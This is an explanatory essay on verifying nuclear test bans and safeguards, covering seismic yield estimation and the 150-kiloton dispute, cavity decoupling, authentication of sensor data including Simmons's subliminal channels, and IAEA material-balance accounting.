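The value of a differs between test sites mainly because of the temperature of the rock deep below them. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that absorbs much less. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger seismic signal when exploded in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and a seismologist who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test will overestimate its yield.

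American scientists had seen the Nevada formula overestimate the yield of one of their own bombs, LONGSHOT, which the United States exploded under an Alaskan island in 1965. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, the announced yield was 80 kilotons, but the formula gave 300. If b, the slope of magnitude against the logarithm of yield, is 0.75, that error corresponds to an offset of 0.43 in magnitude.

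Seismologists could estimate the offset in Kazakhstan without going there. Surface waves and Lg waves largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so they provide a baseline for comparing P waves. Among explosions with equally strong surface waves, seismologists found that North American tests produced weaker P waves than tests in Europe and Asia. The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

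This evidence was good but indirect. An underground explosion can release strain stored in the rock, as a small earthquake does, and that distorts the surface waves used for comparison. A few Soviet explosions of known yield would have given a direct measurement.

### The charge that Moscow broke the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Weapon designers influenced the limit more than seismologists did. Van der Vink and Paine recount that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 at the defence secretary's insistence. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored compliance with any of these three limits.

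The data exchange had to wait for ratification. It would have allowed calibration, because it included the yields of two past explosions for every geologically distinct part of each side's test sites. Senators hesitated to ratify the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, and this delayed the data that would have reduced their doubts. President Carter did not press for ratification because he preferred to negotiate a ban on all tests. The two governments observed the limit without ratifying the treaty and did not exchange the data until June 1988.

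After the limit took effect in the spring of 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for the rock. They recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. If the true offset was 0.35 magnitude units and analysts subtracted half of it, a legal test of 150 kilotons would still have appeared to be about 260 kilotons.

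The Reagan administration made the accusation public and repeated it for years. Its 1987 report to Congress called a number of Soviet tests "a likely violation" of the treaty. But in February of that year, Milo Nordyke of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to favor the Soviet Union, testified that the laboratory's statistical studies showed the Soviets observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

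The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many exceeded the limit. Random error should produce this result if both countries tested right up to 150 kilotons. The study also included an analysis by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, and surface waves where available, the estimated yields averaged 150 kilotons and the largest was 161.

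The accusers also argued that Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had grown markedly larger about two years after the signing. If the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit from the start, the later tests must have exceeded it, but there was little support for that assumption. The Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, and its tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. The Soviet government later offered to let the Americans calibrate the Kazakhstan site. Calibration would also make estimates of past tests there more accurate, so the offer would have been a considerable risk for a government with years of violations to hide.

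#### What "a factor of two" allows

American officials often described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton test, this means that 95 of 100 measurements should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine object that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. If the errors are independent, the chance that two such tests would both pass as legal is less than one in 1,600. A host can't count on random error to hide a violation, because the error is just as likely to make the test look larger as smaller.

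This objection does not apply to systematic error, which shifts every estimate in the same direction. A host that knew of an offset in its favour, and knew that the inspector did not, could exploit it in every test. In Kazakhstan, though, the uncorrected offset worked against the host by making its tests look too large.

Combining several types of wave reduces the random error, but it cannot remove an offset that all the stations share. For tests in Nevada, the factor of uncertainty was 1.45 with P waves, 1.74 with Lg waves and 2.13 with a measure of the explosion's strength based on surface waves. An average weighted toward the most accurate method reduces the factor to 1.33. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) similarly combined P waves with two other measures of size for 96 explosions recorded between 1965 and 1988 at Shagan River, near Semipalatinsk.

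The US government increased its correction several times as the evidence accumulated. In its February 1990 annual report on Soviet compliance, it dropped the phrase about likely violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan and a cable in the ground

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site. These were the first American-run instruments near the site. The Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. One of only 0.01 kilotons showed up clearly at a station 255 km away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at almost the same time.

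Stations inside the country also help estimate yield, because instruments reliably record good Lg waves from tests below about 50 kilotons only within some 2,000 km. In 1979 Washington proposed a station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet government accepted, but Washington withdrew the offer after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 official stations in the Soviet Union. The next year, an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey started a joint network with the Soviet academy.

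The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields at the test site, using a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and an instrument on the surface records how fast the cable shortens. The wave from a bigger bomb expands faster, so analysts can calculate the yield from the speed. Scientists call this a hydrodynamic measurement because rock so close to the explosion behaves like a fluid.

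The administration expected the cable method to have an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock, but the method also needs accurate local knowledge. Van der Vink and Paine report that near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the result by about 50 kilotons. The result also depends on which readings analysts use. For an American explosion of 62 kilotons in granite, they got 110 kilotons when they averaged the readings over 4.5 milliseconds, and 60 when they used a window chosen from experience in the same rock.

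CORRTEX was most useful for calibrating seismometers. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that once a few on-site measurements had fixed the constants for Semipalatinsk, seismic estimates there would be accurate to within the same factor of 1.3, without foreign technicians at every test. Seismometers could also detect a secret explosion elsewhere, whereas a CORRTEX cable works only if the host announces the test in advance.

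Van der Vink and Paine argue that this drawback was part of CORRTEX's appeal, because the administration wanted to delay a total test ban. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for the organisation that had installed the seismometers. But they quote Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defence official, who wrote in 1988 that officials opposed to further limits regarded CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues".

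#### The two tests of 1988

In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other bring its equipment to a nuclear test. The first test was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which apparently put the United States over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS noted that Soviet seismic stations had measured the same test from abroad at 140 kilotons.

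The two results don't conflict, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 155 kilotons is compatible with a yield of about 120 to 200 kilotons. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty. It was probably right, but it was now relying on the allowance for error that Washington had denied to Soviet tests.

*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) estimates the yield of the explosion in Kazakhstan at 113 kilotons, using both body waves and surface waves. Seismologists had worked out the calibration curves before the test, so the estimate was not fitted to it. Even a true yield 1.3 times as large would be 147 kilotons, which is within the limit.

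More evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests. A station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of them, and all four seismic estimates agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3, though four tests are a small sample. The United States also held Soviet figures for the 1988 test and five earlier ones. It refused to release them, even though Soviet officials had indicated that they did not object.

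The two governments signed a new protocol to the treaty in June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each side gained the right to make hydrodynamic measurements on site and to record seismic waves at three designated stations in the other country. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock and take samples. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. The Soviet Union carried out its last test a month later, before the treaty entered into force, so the Americans never used these rights at a Soviet explosion.

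### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Calibration helps little if the inspector can't tell whether an explosion took place. Under a total ban, this is the main problem, because even the smallest test would be a violation and small earthquakes are common.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that over 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union had to be earthquakes simply because they were too deep or in an implausible place for a test. For the rest, seismologists look at how the source moved. An explosion pushes outwards on the rock in all directions and produces mainly compressional (P) waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other, which produces much more sideways shaking and stronger surface waves relative to the P waves.

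These methods were still young when the nuclear powers discussed a total ban in the early 1960s, and the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained events. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year and three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. He believed American negotiators had indicated that two or three visits would be enough, which the Americans denied. The United States first asked for eight to ten and later came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three. The treaty of August 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

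The practical difference between three and seven inspections depended on how many seismic events remained unexplained. Suppose seismologists could not explain 70 events a year, and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors picked sites at random, seven visits would give them a 10% chance of finding it, and three visits about 4%. If better seismology cut the list to 14, the chances would rise to 50% and about 21%. Three inspections with the shorter list would therefore be more likely to find the test than seven with the longer one. Real inspectors would not choose at random, but they would also benefit from a shorter list. The negotiators argued over the number of visits because they could bargain over it, whereas shortening the list took years of research.

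Later research also weakened the old fear that a state might hide a test by setting off the bomb just after a large earthquake. On one Norwegian recording, the waves from a Soviet test of about half a kiloton arrived roughly a minute after those from a strong earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union. The explosion was invisible on the ordinary trace but stood out plainly when analysts filtered out the low frequencies. A state would also have to predict the earthquake, or keep a bomb ready in the ground until one happened.

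Mine and quarry blasts are harder to rule out because, like nuclear tests, they push outwards. Engineers usually fire large blasts as a series of charges about a fifth of a second apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern, but a blast without the pattern may still be industrial. Ringdal (1989) wrote that no seismic method could then reliably distinguish small nuclear explosions from chemical ones of similar yield. Industrial explosions of one kiloton or more occurred less than once a year, so the problem was mainly smaller signals, including those from larger nuclear tests that had been muffled.

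### Muffling a test in a cavity

Normally engineers pack a bomb tightly into its hole. The explosion crushes and permanently displaces the surrounding rock, which creates strong seismic waves. If the bomb instead hangs in a large empty cavity, the pressure spreads over a much greater area of wall. Above a certain cavity size, the rock flexes and springs back without breaking. Seismologists call such an explosion fully decoupled, and making the cavity any larger won't weaken its low-frequency waves further.

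The United States tested decoupling, which muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, in a salt dome. It first exploded a 5.3-kiloton bomb, called Salmon, and in 1966 set off a 0.38-kiloton bomb, called Sterling, in the cavity that Salmon had left. The experiment showed that full decoupling weakens low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70, which lowers the magnitude by log 70, or 1.85. With the illustrative constants for Semipalatinsk, a five-kiloton test would have a magnitude of about 5.0 if packed tightly and 3.1 if fully decoupled. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a network inside the Soviet Union could detect events down to a magnitude of 2.0 to 2.5, but could confidently identify them only down to 3.5. An inspector would therefore detect the decoupled test but might not be able to identify it as a nuclear explosion.

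High frequencies are harder to muffle. For a one-kiloton explosion, the reduction in the signal falls from a factor of 70 to about 7 at 20 cycles a second. The host's muffling is therefore much less effective against stations close enough to record these frequencies.

Digging the cavity is a large project. In salt, full decoupling requires a radius of about 25 metres for one kiloton, and the radius grows with the cube root of the yield:

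radius = 25 × ∛Y metres

Hiding a five-kiloton test would require a cavity with a radius of 43 metres, large enough to hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal. A host could blast out the cavity with another nuclear explosion, but by the Salmon and Sterling figures that explosion would need about 14 times the yield of the test it was meant to hide. The host could instead dissolve the salt with water, but this would take many months and leave enormous quantities of brine to dispose of. At depths much greater than a kilometre, the weight of the rock slowly squeezes an empty cavity shut.

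A smaller cavity can strengthen the seismic signal. For a one-kiloton bomb, a radius of about two metres does this because the explosion spends less energy melting rock. The signal falls below that of a tightly packed bomb only when the radius exceeds about four metres. The host must also keep radioactive gas from leaking out and the roof from collapsing.

For these reasons, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that decoupling was not a practical way to hide tests above 10 kilotons. Between about 1 and 10 kilotons, it thought monitoring would require stations inside the monitored country and rules for large chemical explosions. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, it found no convincing evidence that seismologists could identify a decoupled test with the methods of the time. The dispute over an American claim that China secretly tested a weapon in 2020 also concerns very small signals.

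### Building the network before the treaty

Most of these estimates were for networks that did not exist. The disarmament conference in Geneva had begun to address this in 1976, when it set up the Group of Scientific Experts on Sweden's initiative. No treaty banned all tests, and governments disagreed about whether they wanted one. The group worked on how countries could collect, exchange and process seismic data together, and did not address whether tests should be banned.

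It first tested the system in late 1984. Analysts at stations in dozens of countries measured the arrival times and strengths of the waves they recorded, and sent the figures over the weather services' telecommunications network. This kept the messages short, but recipients could not check the figures against the original recordings. In the main phase of a second test, in 1991, participants also sent the recorded waveforms, and experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed them. This allowed seismologists to re-measure signals recorded in other countries. The third test began in January 1995 with a single prototype data centre near Washington.

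These trials exposed practical faults while nobody's compliance was at stake. They also gave negotiators a working model for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary ones that supply them on request, with digital signatures to reveal tampering. The treaty has not entered into force, but most of the network is running. A data centre in Vienna sends all member states the recordings and a list of the events it has located. The treaty leaves governments to judge whether any of these events was a nuclear test.

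## Proving that data from the host's territory are genuine

The Soviet Union could not tamper with a seismometer in Norway, but small or muffled nuclear tests may show up clearly only on instruments inside the testing country. There, the host's technicians can reach the equipment, and the host's cables carry the data abroad. An inspector who receives a record with no sign of a test needs to know that the host has not tampered with the equipment or the data.

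Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem for years as a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He assumed that both sides would cheat if they could. The inspector fears that the host will alter the data, invent them, or hide a test by replaying a recording from a quiet hour. The host fears that the foreign instrument will transmit more than the treaty allows. If the inspector announces a violation, other governments have to decide whether the inspector fabricated the evidence.

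### From encrypted reports to signed ones

The obvious first step is to encrypt everything the sensor sends. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit report followed by 16 zeros. The sensor encrypts all 64 bits as one block, using a cipher in which every output bit depends on every input bit. The inspector decrypts the block and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. If the host alters the block without the key, the decrypted result is unpredictable and has only a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of ending in 16 zeros. The host can't change one digit of the report and leave the rest intact, as it could when the digit-by-digit cipher let it change 160 kilotons to 140.

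But the host sees only scrambled bits leaving its territory, and they could contain anything the instrument has picked up.

The inspector could hand over the key after each message and use a new key for the next. The host would then decrypt the message and check that it contained only the expected reading. But by then any stolen secret would have left the country, and Simmons warns that a long message could make the risk unacceptable. The host can't have the key earlier, because with a single-key cipher anyone who can decrypt a message can also forge one. The method also can't prove to other governments who wrote a message, because once both sides have the key, either could have written it.

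A third method is to send the reading unencrypted, so the host can check it at once, and to attach an authenticator, which is a tag made with a secret key. How well the tag protects the reading depends on how much secret information the sensor and the inspector share.

Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, illustrates the smallest case with orders to buy or sell a share, and the same scheme works for the reports "test" and "no test". Beforehand, the inspector tosses two coins and stores the results in the sensor. The first coin decides whether a genuine "test" carries the tag Hi or Lo, and the second decides the tag for "no test". A host that intercepts "test, Hi" learns the result of the first toss but must guess the second to change the report to "no test", so the inspector has an even chance of detecting the change.

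Two coins allow four keys. In general, with K possible keys, a host with unlimited computing power can always deceive the inspector with a probability of at least

P = 1/√K

which is one half for four keys. For the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard, a common cipher of the 1980s, it is 1 in 2²⁸, or about four in a billion. A real host does much worse than that, because it would first have to break the cipher. Simmons put the practical security some eight or nine orders of magnitude above the theoretical limit. The theoretical guarantee does not depend on the host's computers, but it uses up fresh secret keys with every message.

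A seismic station sends far too much data for that, about 100 million bits a day according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Shared keys also leave other governments in doubt, because an inspector who can check a tag can also produce one, and so could attach a valid tag to an invented reading of 160 kilotons.

Digital signatures solve part of this problem by using two keys. The sensor signs each message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one. The host receives the public key in advance and checks every message before it leaves the country, so neither side has to take any message on trust.

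An inspector who knows the private key can still forge evidence of a violation. A party could also disown a signed message by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected. According to Anderson, Sandia's designers addressed these problems in the test-ban sensors by having the instrument generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. The instrument sat in a steel tube in a drill hole filled with concrete, and anyone who tried to dig it out would shake the seismometer and be detected. Random inspections added to this protection.

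The side that did not build the instrument would still suspect hidden functions. Several proposals therefore had one side build a number of identical devices and the other take some of them apart. Suppose the builder supplies ten, one of them rigged, and the other side dismantles nine and installs the tenth. If the rigging is visible, the rigged device escapes discovery only one time in ten. (Instruments that measure warheads raise the same suspicion.)

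The private key also has to stay secret for years in a place the host controls. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in the Sandia report *Authentication Without Secrets*, call such systems brittle because an adversary who extracts the key can forge messages at will, and the forgeries look exactly like genuine data. They add that keeping a secret is much harder than protecting public information from alteration. Checking a signature requires only public information, so the weak point is the signing unit, which holds the private key.

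### Linking several signatures

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) later proposed linking two or more private authentication channels so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. For example, a reading might pass through a signing unit from the inspector, then one from the host, and perhaps one from a neutral country. The report would count as genuine only if all the signatures were valid.

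He made four claims for the scheme:

- Nobody has to keep any part of the data secret from any participant at any time.
- No party can produce an undetectable forgery, and neither can any group that includes fewer than all the parties.
- No party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence that the data are authentic.
- A third party, such as an arbiter, can be persuaded by logic that the data are authentic.

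The second claim follows if a forger needs every key. An inspector who wants to invent a violation lacks the host's key, and a host that wants to hide one lacks the inspector's. The parties could forge data if they all colluded, but then none of them would be deceived.

The third claim deals with the defecting official. Suppose the host carries out an illegal test and then publishes its own key so that it can call its signature worthless. The inspector still trusts the data because it knows its own key is safe. With only two units, an outsider might be less sure, because the inspector could now forge both signatures. A third unit, supplied by the outsider or someone it trusts, would remove that doubt.

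Simmons concluded that, after nearly two decades of work, "a complete technical solution is in hand". That is too strong unless one also accepts his assumptions that a suitable data acquisition system exists and that the parties can deceive each other only by manipulating its data, for instance by forging, modifying or retransmitting them. He did not claim that the scheme could show whether the sensor was measuring the right thing.

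Later designers wanted the host to be able to remove sensitive data as well as read them. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes an American device called the Red Box, which uses both secret and public keys to sign and pass on data from a set of sensors. The host can review and redact the data, and the inspector can still be confident that the remaining data are authentic.

### A hidden message in a valid signature

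Whenever the same report has more than one valid authenticator, a host can read all of it, confirm that the signature is valid, and still let a secret out.

Suppose that tags 274 and 811 are both valid for the report "missile present". The inspector has built the sensor to attach 274 to send a hidden 0 and 811 to send a hidden 1. The host finds nothing wrong with the report or either tag, but the inspector learns one extra bit from each message. Ten messages carry ten hidden bits, enough to distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, positions. The sequence 1011001110, for example, is 718 in binary and could stand for silo 718.

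Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He explained it with a story about two prisoners who may exchange letters only through the warden, who reads everything. The prisoners authenticate their letters because they expect him to forge some, and they can then use the authentication to plan their escape. In arms control, the host is the warden, and the sensor and the inspector are the prisoners.

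In Simmons's first version, the hidden bits weakened the authentication. If two encrypted blocks are valid for each 48-bit report instead of one, a forger who guesses at random is twice as likely to succeed, with a chance of one in 32,768. Simmons then found that some digital signatures have unused capacity. With these signatures, the signed message is about three times as long as the report. One third is the report and another third provides the authentication. The last third does nothing useful, so it can carry a hidden message as long as the report.

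He demonstrated this on two signature schemes. J. M. Pollard broke one of them within a week of Simmons's talk, but the other, by Taher ElGamal, can be followed with small numbers. The public numbers are 23, 5 and 8. The private key is 6, because 5⁶ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. (With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to work back to the private key.) To sign the report 7, the sensor picks a random number r and calculates x, the remainder when 5ʳ is divided by 23. It then finds a number y such that

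6x + ry leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 22

The signature consists of x and y. The host knows neither 6 nor r. It multiplies 8ˣ by xʸ, divides the product by 23 and checks that the remainder is 17, the same as for 5⁷.

If r is 3, x is 10 and y is 19. If r is 5, x is 20 and y is 17. The host's check gives 17 in both cases. But an inspector who knows the private key can put x and y back into the equation and solve for r. The sensor can therefore use r to send a hidden 3 or 5, while the host believes r is random.

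An inspector who does not know the private key can't do this calculation, so generating the key inside the sealed sensor would help, but it would not be enough. Anderson describes another method, for the related Digital Signature Algorithm. Certain bits of the signature, say bits 72 to 81, are chosen in advance to carry the message. The sensor then tries random numbers until those ten bits match the message, which takes about 1,024 attempts on average. The inspector can read the message from those bits without knowing the private key.

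Anderson's solution is to use a signature method without random numbers, such as a form of RSA that allows only one valid signature for each message. This leaves no choice of signature that could hide a secret message, but the report itself might still hide one. Simmons assumed that the host knows beforehand exactly what the report should say, which is realistic for a yes or no. But the last digits of a seismic reading are mostly background noise, and a rigged sensor could change them to spell out a secret message. Even a host with its own seismometer next to the foreign one could not predict every digit.

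### The missile shell game

Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces the discovery of these channels to a plan for counting missiles. He recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos, without revealing which silos held them. The plan would need messages with signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

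According to Anderson, giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, and an observer could not tell whether a truck was carrying a missile. The press called the plan the "missile shell game", after the fairground trick of guessing which shell hides a pea. A Soviet sensor in each silo would produce a single signed bit showing whether a missile was there and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility. To be sure of destroying the 100 missiles, the Soviet Union would have had to attack all 1,000 silos. If each report from an occupied silo also carried ten hidden bits giving the silo's number, it would have had to attack only 100, at least until the trucks moved the missiles again.

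Simmons writes that the earliest subliminal channels could carry only a couple of bits. Two bits would show which quarter of the field a report came from, and each quarter held 250 silos. Moscow could have learned how many missiles were in each quarter, but not which silos to aim at. To assemble the ten bits needed to identify a silo from several reports, it would have had to know which reports came from the same silo, and the American relay could have tried to prevent that by shuffling them.

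It is also unclear how the hidden channel would have worked in the 1978 equipment. Simmons wrote his account about twenty years later, partly from notes he could no longer fully follow. A sensor could have hidden its serial number in the signature, for instance, but Moscow would still have needed to find out where the Americans had installed that sensor. The type of missile is uncertain too, because SALT II did not limit the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles, and Simmons may have been thinking of the newer MX. The United States never put the plan into practice, reportedly because of its cost rather than the flaw Simmons had found.

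The mathematics, which Simmons published in the 1980s, is well established, and anyone can check it. He wrote that by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could potentially conceal a couple of hundred bits.

### Signed data in the test-ban network

The test-ban treaty's monitoring network has to produce data that many governments can trust. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 Sandia report, Draelos recommended public-key authentication for such multilateral systems and advised using it at all critical stations. Public-key authentication lets any number of governments check the data without gaining the ability to forge them, which a shared key would give to every government that held it.

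The stations' instruments sign the data as they produce them. The *CD1.1 User Manual* from Güralp, which makes seismic equipment, describes how one product does this. The equipment gathers the readings from a channel into a block and computes a hash, a short string of digits that works as a fingerprint of the data. A separate hardware unit signs the hash with a private key that stays inside the unit, and attaches the signature to the data. The receiver recomputes the hash from the data that arrive and uses the public key to check that it matches the signed one.

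If someone changes a single reading in transit, the hash changes and the check fails. If someone resends a quiet hour of data from yesterday, the signature is still valid, but the data carry yesterday's date, as long as the signed block includes the time. A transmission error or an outdated key can also make the check fail, so a failure does not prove cheating, but analysts should not rely on that block until they know the reason.

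The receiver also needs to know that a public key really belongs to the station. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* (1997), Craft pointed out that authentication therefore requires a trustworthy system for generating and distributing keys. The network uses certificates, which are signed statements that link a public key to its owner. *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, an announcement by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, describes a course held in April 2026 that taught the people responsible for keys at the stations to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them.

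Keys sometimes need replacing. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, a Sandia paper from 1999, reports a test of the command that makes a station's equipment create a new pair and hand over the new public key. (Radionuclide stations look for radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion in the air.)

This arrangement differs from Simmons's chain, in which the inspector and the host each contribute a unit. The network's signatures mainly protect the data from tampering by the host or anyone else along the route after they leave the signing hardware. They protect less well against a host that controls the station, because its staff work with the signing equipment and could try to give it false readings to sign.

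Governments that have the original signed data and the station's public key can authenticate the data themselves, so they do not have to trust the data centre in Vienna either. That matters because a 1996 Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, identified the centre as a potential single point of failure.

Future quantum computers could make today's common signature methods unsafe. Mukhortova's poster for a conference of the treaty's organisation compared signatures with shared-key tags. The tags are faster, need no certificates and can resist quantum computers. But they can't prove to an outsider which of the key's holders produced a message, so new signature methods would probably serve the network better than a return to shared keys.

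### False readings with valid signatures

The hardware computes a signature after the sensor takes its measurement. If the host puts a radiation detector behind a lead plate, the detector correctly measures the weak radiation that gets through, and the hardware signs the result. The same happens if the host puts a seismometer in the wrong place or on soft material that absorbs vibrations. The host could also disconnect the sensor and feed a recording of quiet ground into the signing unit. More signatures, as in Simmons's chain, do not help if all the units sign the same false reading.

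Wrong calibration can be just as misleading, and it may be an honest mistake. Suppose a technician halves a seismometer's sensitivity and nobody records the change. The ground motion appears half as large, which lowers the magnitude by log 2, or 0.3. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, as in the earlier example, the estimated yield falls by a factor of 2.5. A 300-kiloton test would look like one of about 120 kilotons, below the old 150-kiloton limit.

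Averaging ten equally weighted stations would reduce the error. If the other nine were correct, the average magnitude would be off by only 0.03, and the estimated yield would be about 275 kilotons. But a very small test may register clearly at only one or two stations, leaving few readings to average.

Bazarragchaa, Martysevich and colleagues explain in *Revalidation process for IMS waveform technologies stations* that a station in the test-ban network must again be shown to meet the minimum requirements after any equipment change that significantly affects its response, its ability to detect events or the availability of its data. This procedure works only if somebody reports or notices the change.

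Earthquakes can reveal an unreported change to a seismic station. Many stations record the same large earthquake, and a station that always shows weaker shaking than expected from its past records and those of its neighbours probably has a fault. A host could avoid this test by reducing the station's sensitivity only during the hour of a bomb explosion. Analysts would then have to notice that one station's record of a single event did not match the others.

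## Keeping a complete record when the host holds the material and the recordings

The IAEA checks nuclear plants in countries that have promised under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons. A plant's operator handles the uranium every day, so the IAEA has to start from the operator's own accounts and find ways to test them. Records from neighbouring plants can't expose an error in those accounts, as records from neighbouring seismic stations can when one station misreports an earthquake.

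### How inspectors audit a nuclear plant

The state declares its plants, their design and the nuclear material in each, and reports what arrives and leaves. Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's books, and the books with the material itself. They count containers, weigh some of them and take samples for the agency's laboratories, because a cylinder of the right weight may hold uranium enriched to a different level than declared. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. Inspectors also wipe walls and machines with cloth swabs, which can pick up stray particles from work the operator never declared.

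Measuring everything at every visit would take too long. Once inspectors have measured a cylinder, they can close it with a seal that nobody can open and refasten without leaving traces, and at the next visit they only check the seal. Cameras film places where staff have to keep moving items. Seals and cameras provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has changed or moved an item unseen.

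Sometimes the agency and the operator share an instrument, such as the scale under a cylinder, because a second one would not fit or would disrupt the work. Inspectors then have to test the instrument with their own weights, seal its housing and copy its signal before it reaches the operator's computer, so that their reading does not depend on the operator's figure.

### A material balance and its errors

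A hypothetical plant processes uranium enriched to 60%. It starts the year with 300 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, so it should have 320 kg left. Inspectors find 314 kg.

unaccounted for = 300 + 200 − 180 − 314 = 6 kg

None of these weights is exact. Suppose the typical error (one standard deviation) is 3 kg for each of the two stocktakings and 2 kg each for the year's receipts and shipments. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the balance is

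√(3² + 2² + 2² + 3²) = 5.1 kg

A plant where nothing was stolen would show a shortfall of 6 kg or more about one year in eight, and a surplus of that size just as often. The missing 6 kg is therefore no evidence of theft, but it does not rule theft out, because a theft of 6 kg would give the same result.

If inspectors accept one false alarm in 20 years, they will raise the alarm at a shortfall of 8.4 kg. They would have a 50% chance of detecting a theft of 8.4 kg and a 95% chance of detecting one of 17 kg. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, which at 60% enrichment means about 42 kg of uranium. The balance would almost certainly reveal a loss of that size. But in a plant ten times as large with the same percentage errors, the alarm threshold would be 84 kg, and a theft of 42 kg would trigger it only about one time in five.

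A thief who took 5 kg a year would have about a three-in-four chance of escaping an alarm in any single year. But after ten years of theft, inspectors could also draw up one balance for the whole period. Each year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so the errors of the stocktakings in between cancel out. The typical error of the ten-year balance is only 9.9 kg, so a shortfall of 50 kg would stand out. A scale that overstated every delivery by 2.5% could produce the same shortfall without any theft.

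A balance of zero can also hide a theft. If the operator steals 6 kg from a delivery of 200 kg and records 194 kg, the books agree with the stock. Inspectors can detect the theft only by comparing the entry with the sender's records or by weighing the delivery themselves.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it should include. A state that declares ten cylinders of uranium and hides an eleventh has made a correct but incomplete declaration. A material balance can't reveal the eleventh cylinder if its uranium was never recorded.

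The agency relies heavily on the Additional Protocol to look for undeclared material. This supplementary agreement gives it more information and access to more places. Iran applied the protocol provisionally but stopped in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) states that without the protocol the agency cannot credibly assure others that Iran has no undeclared material.

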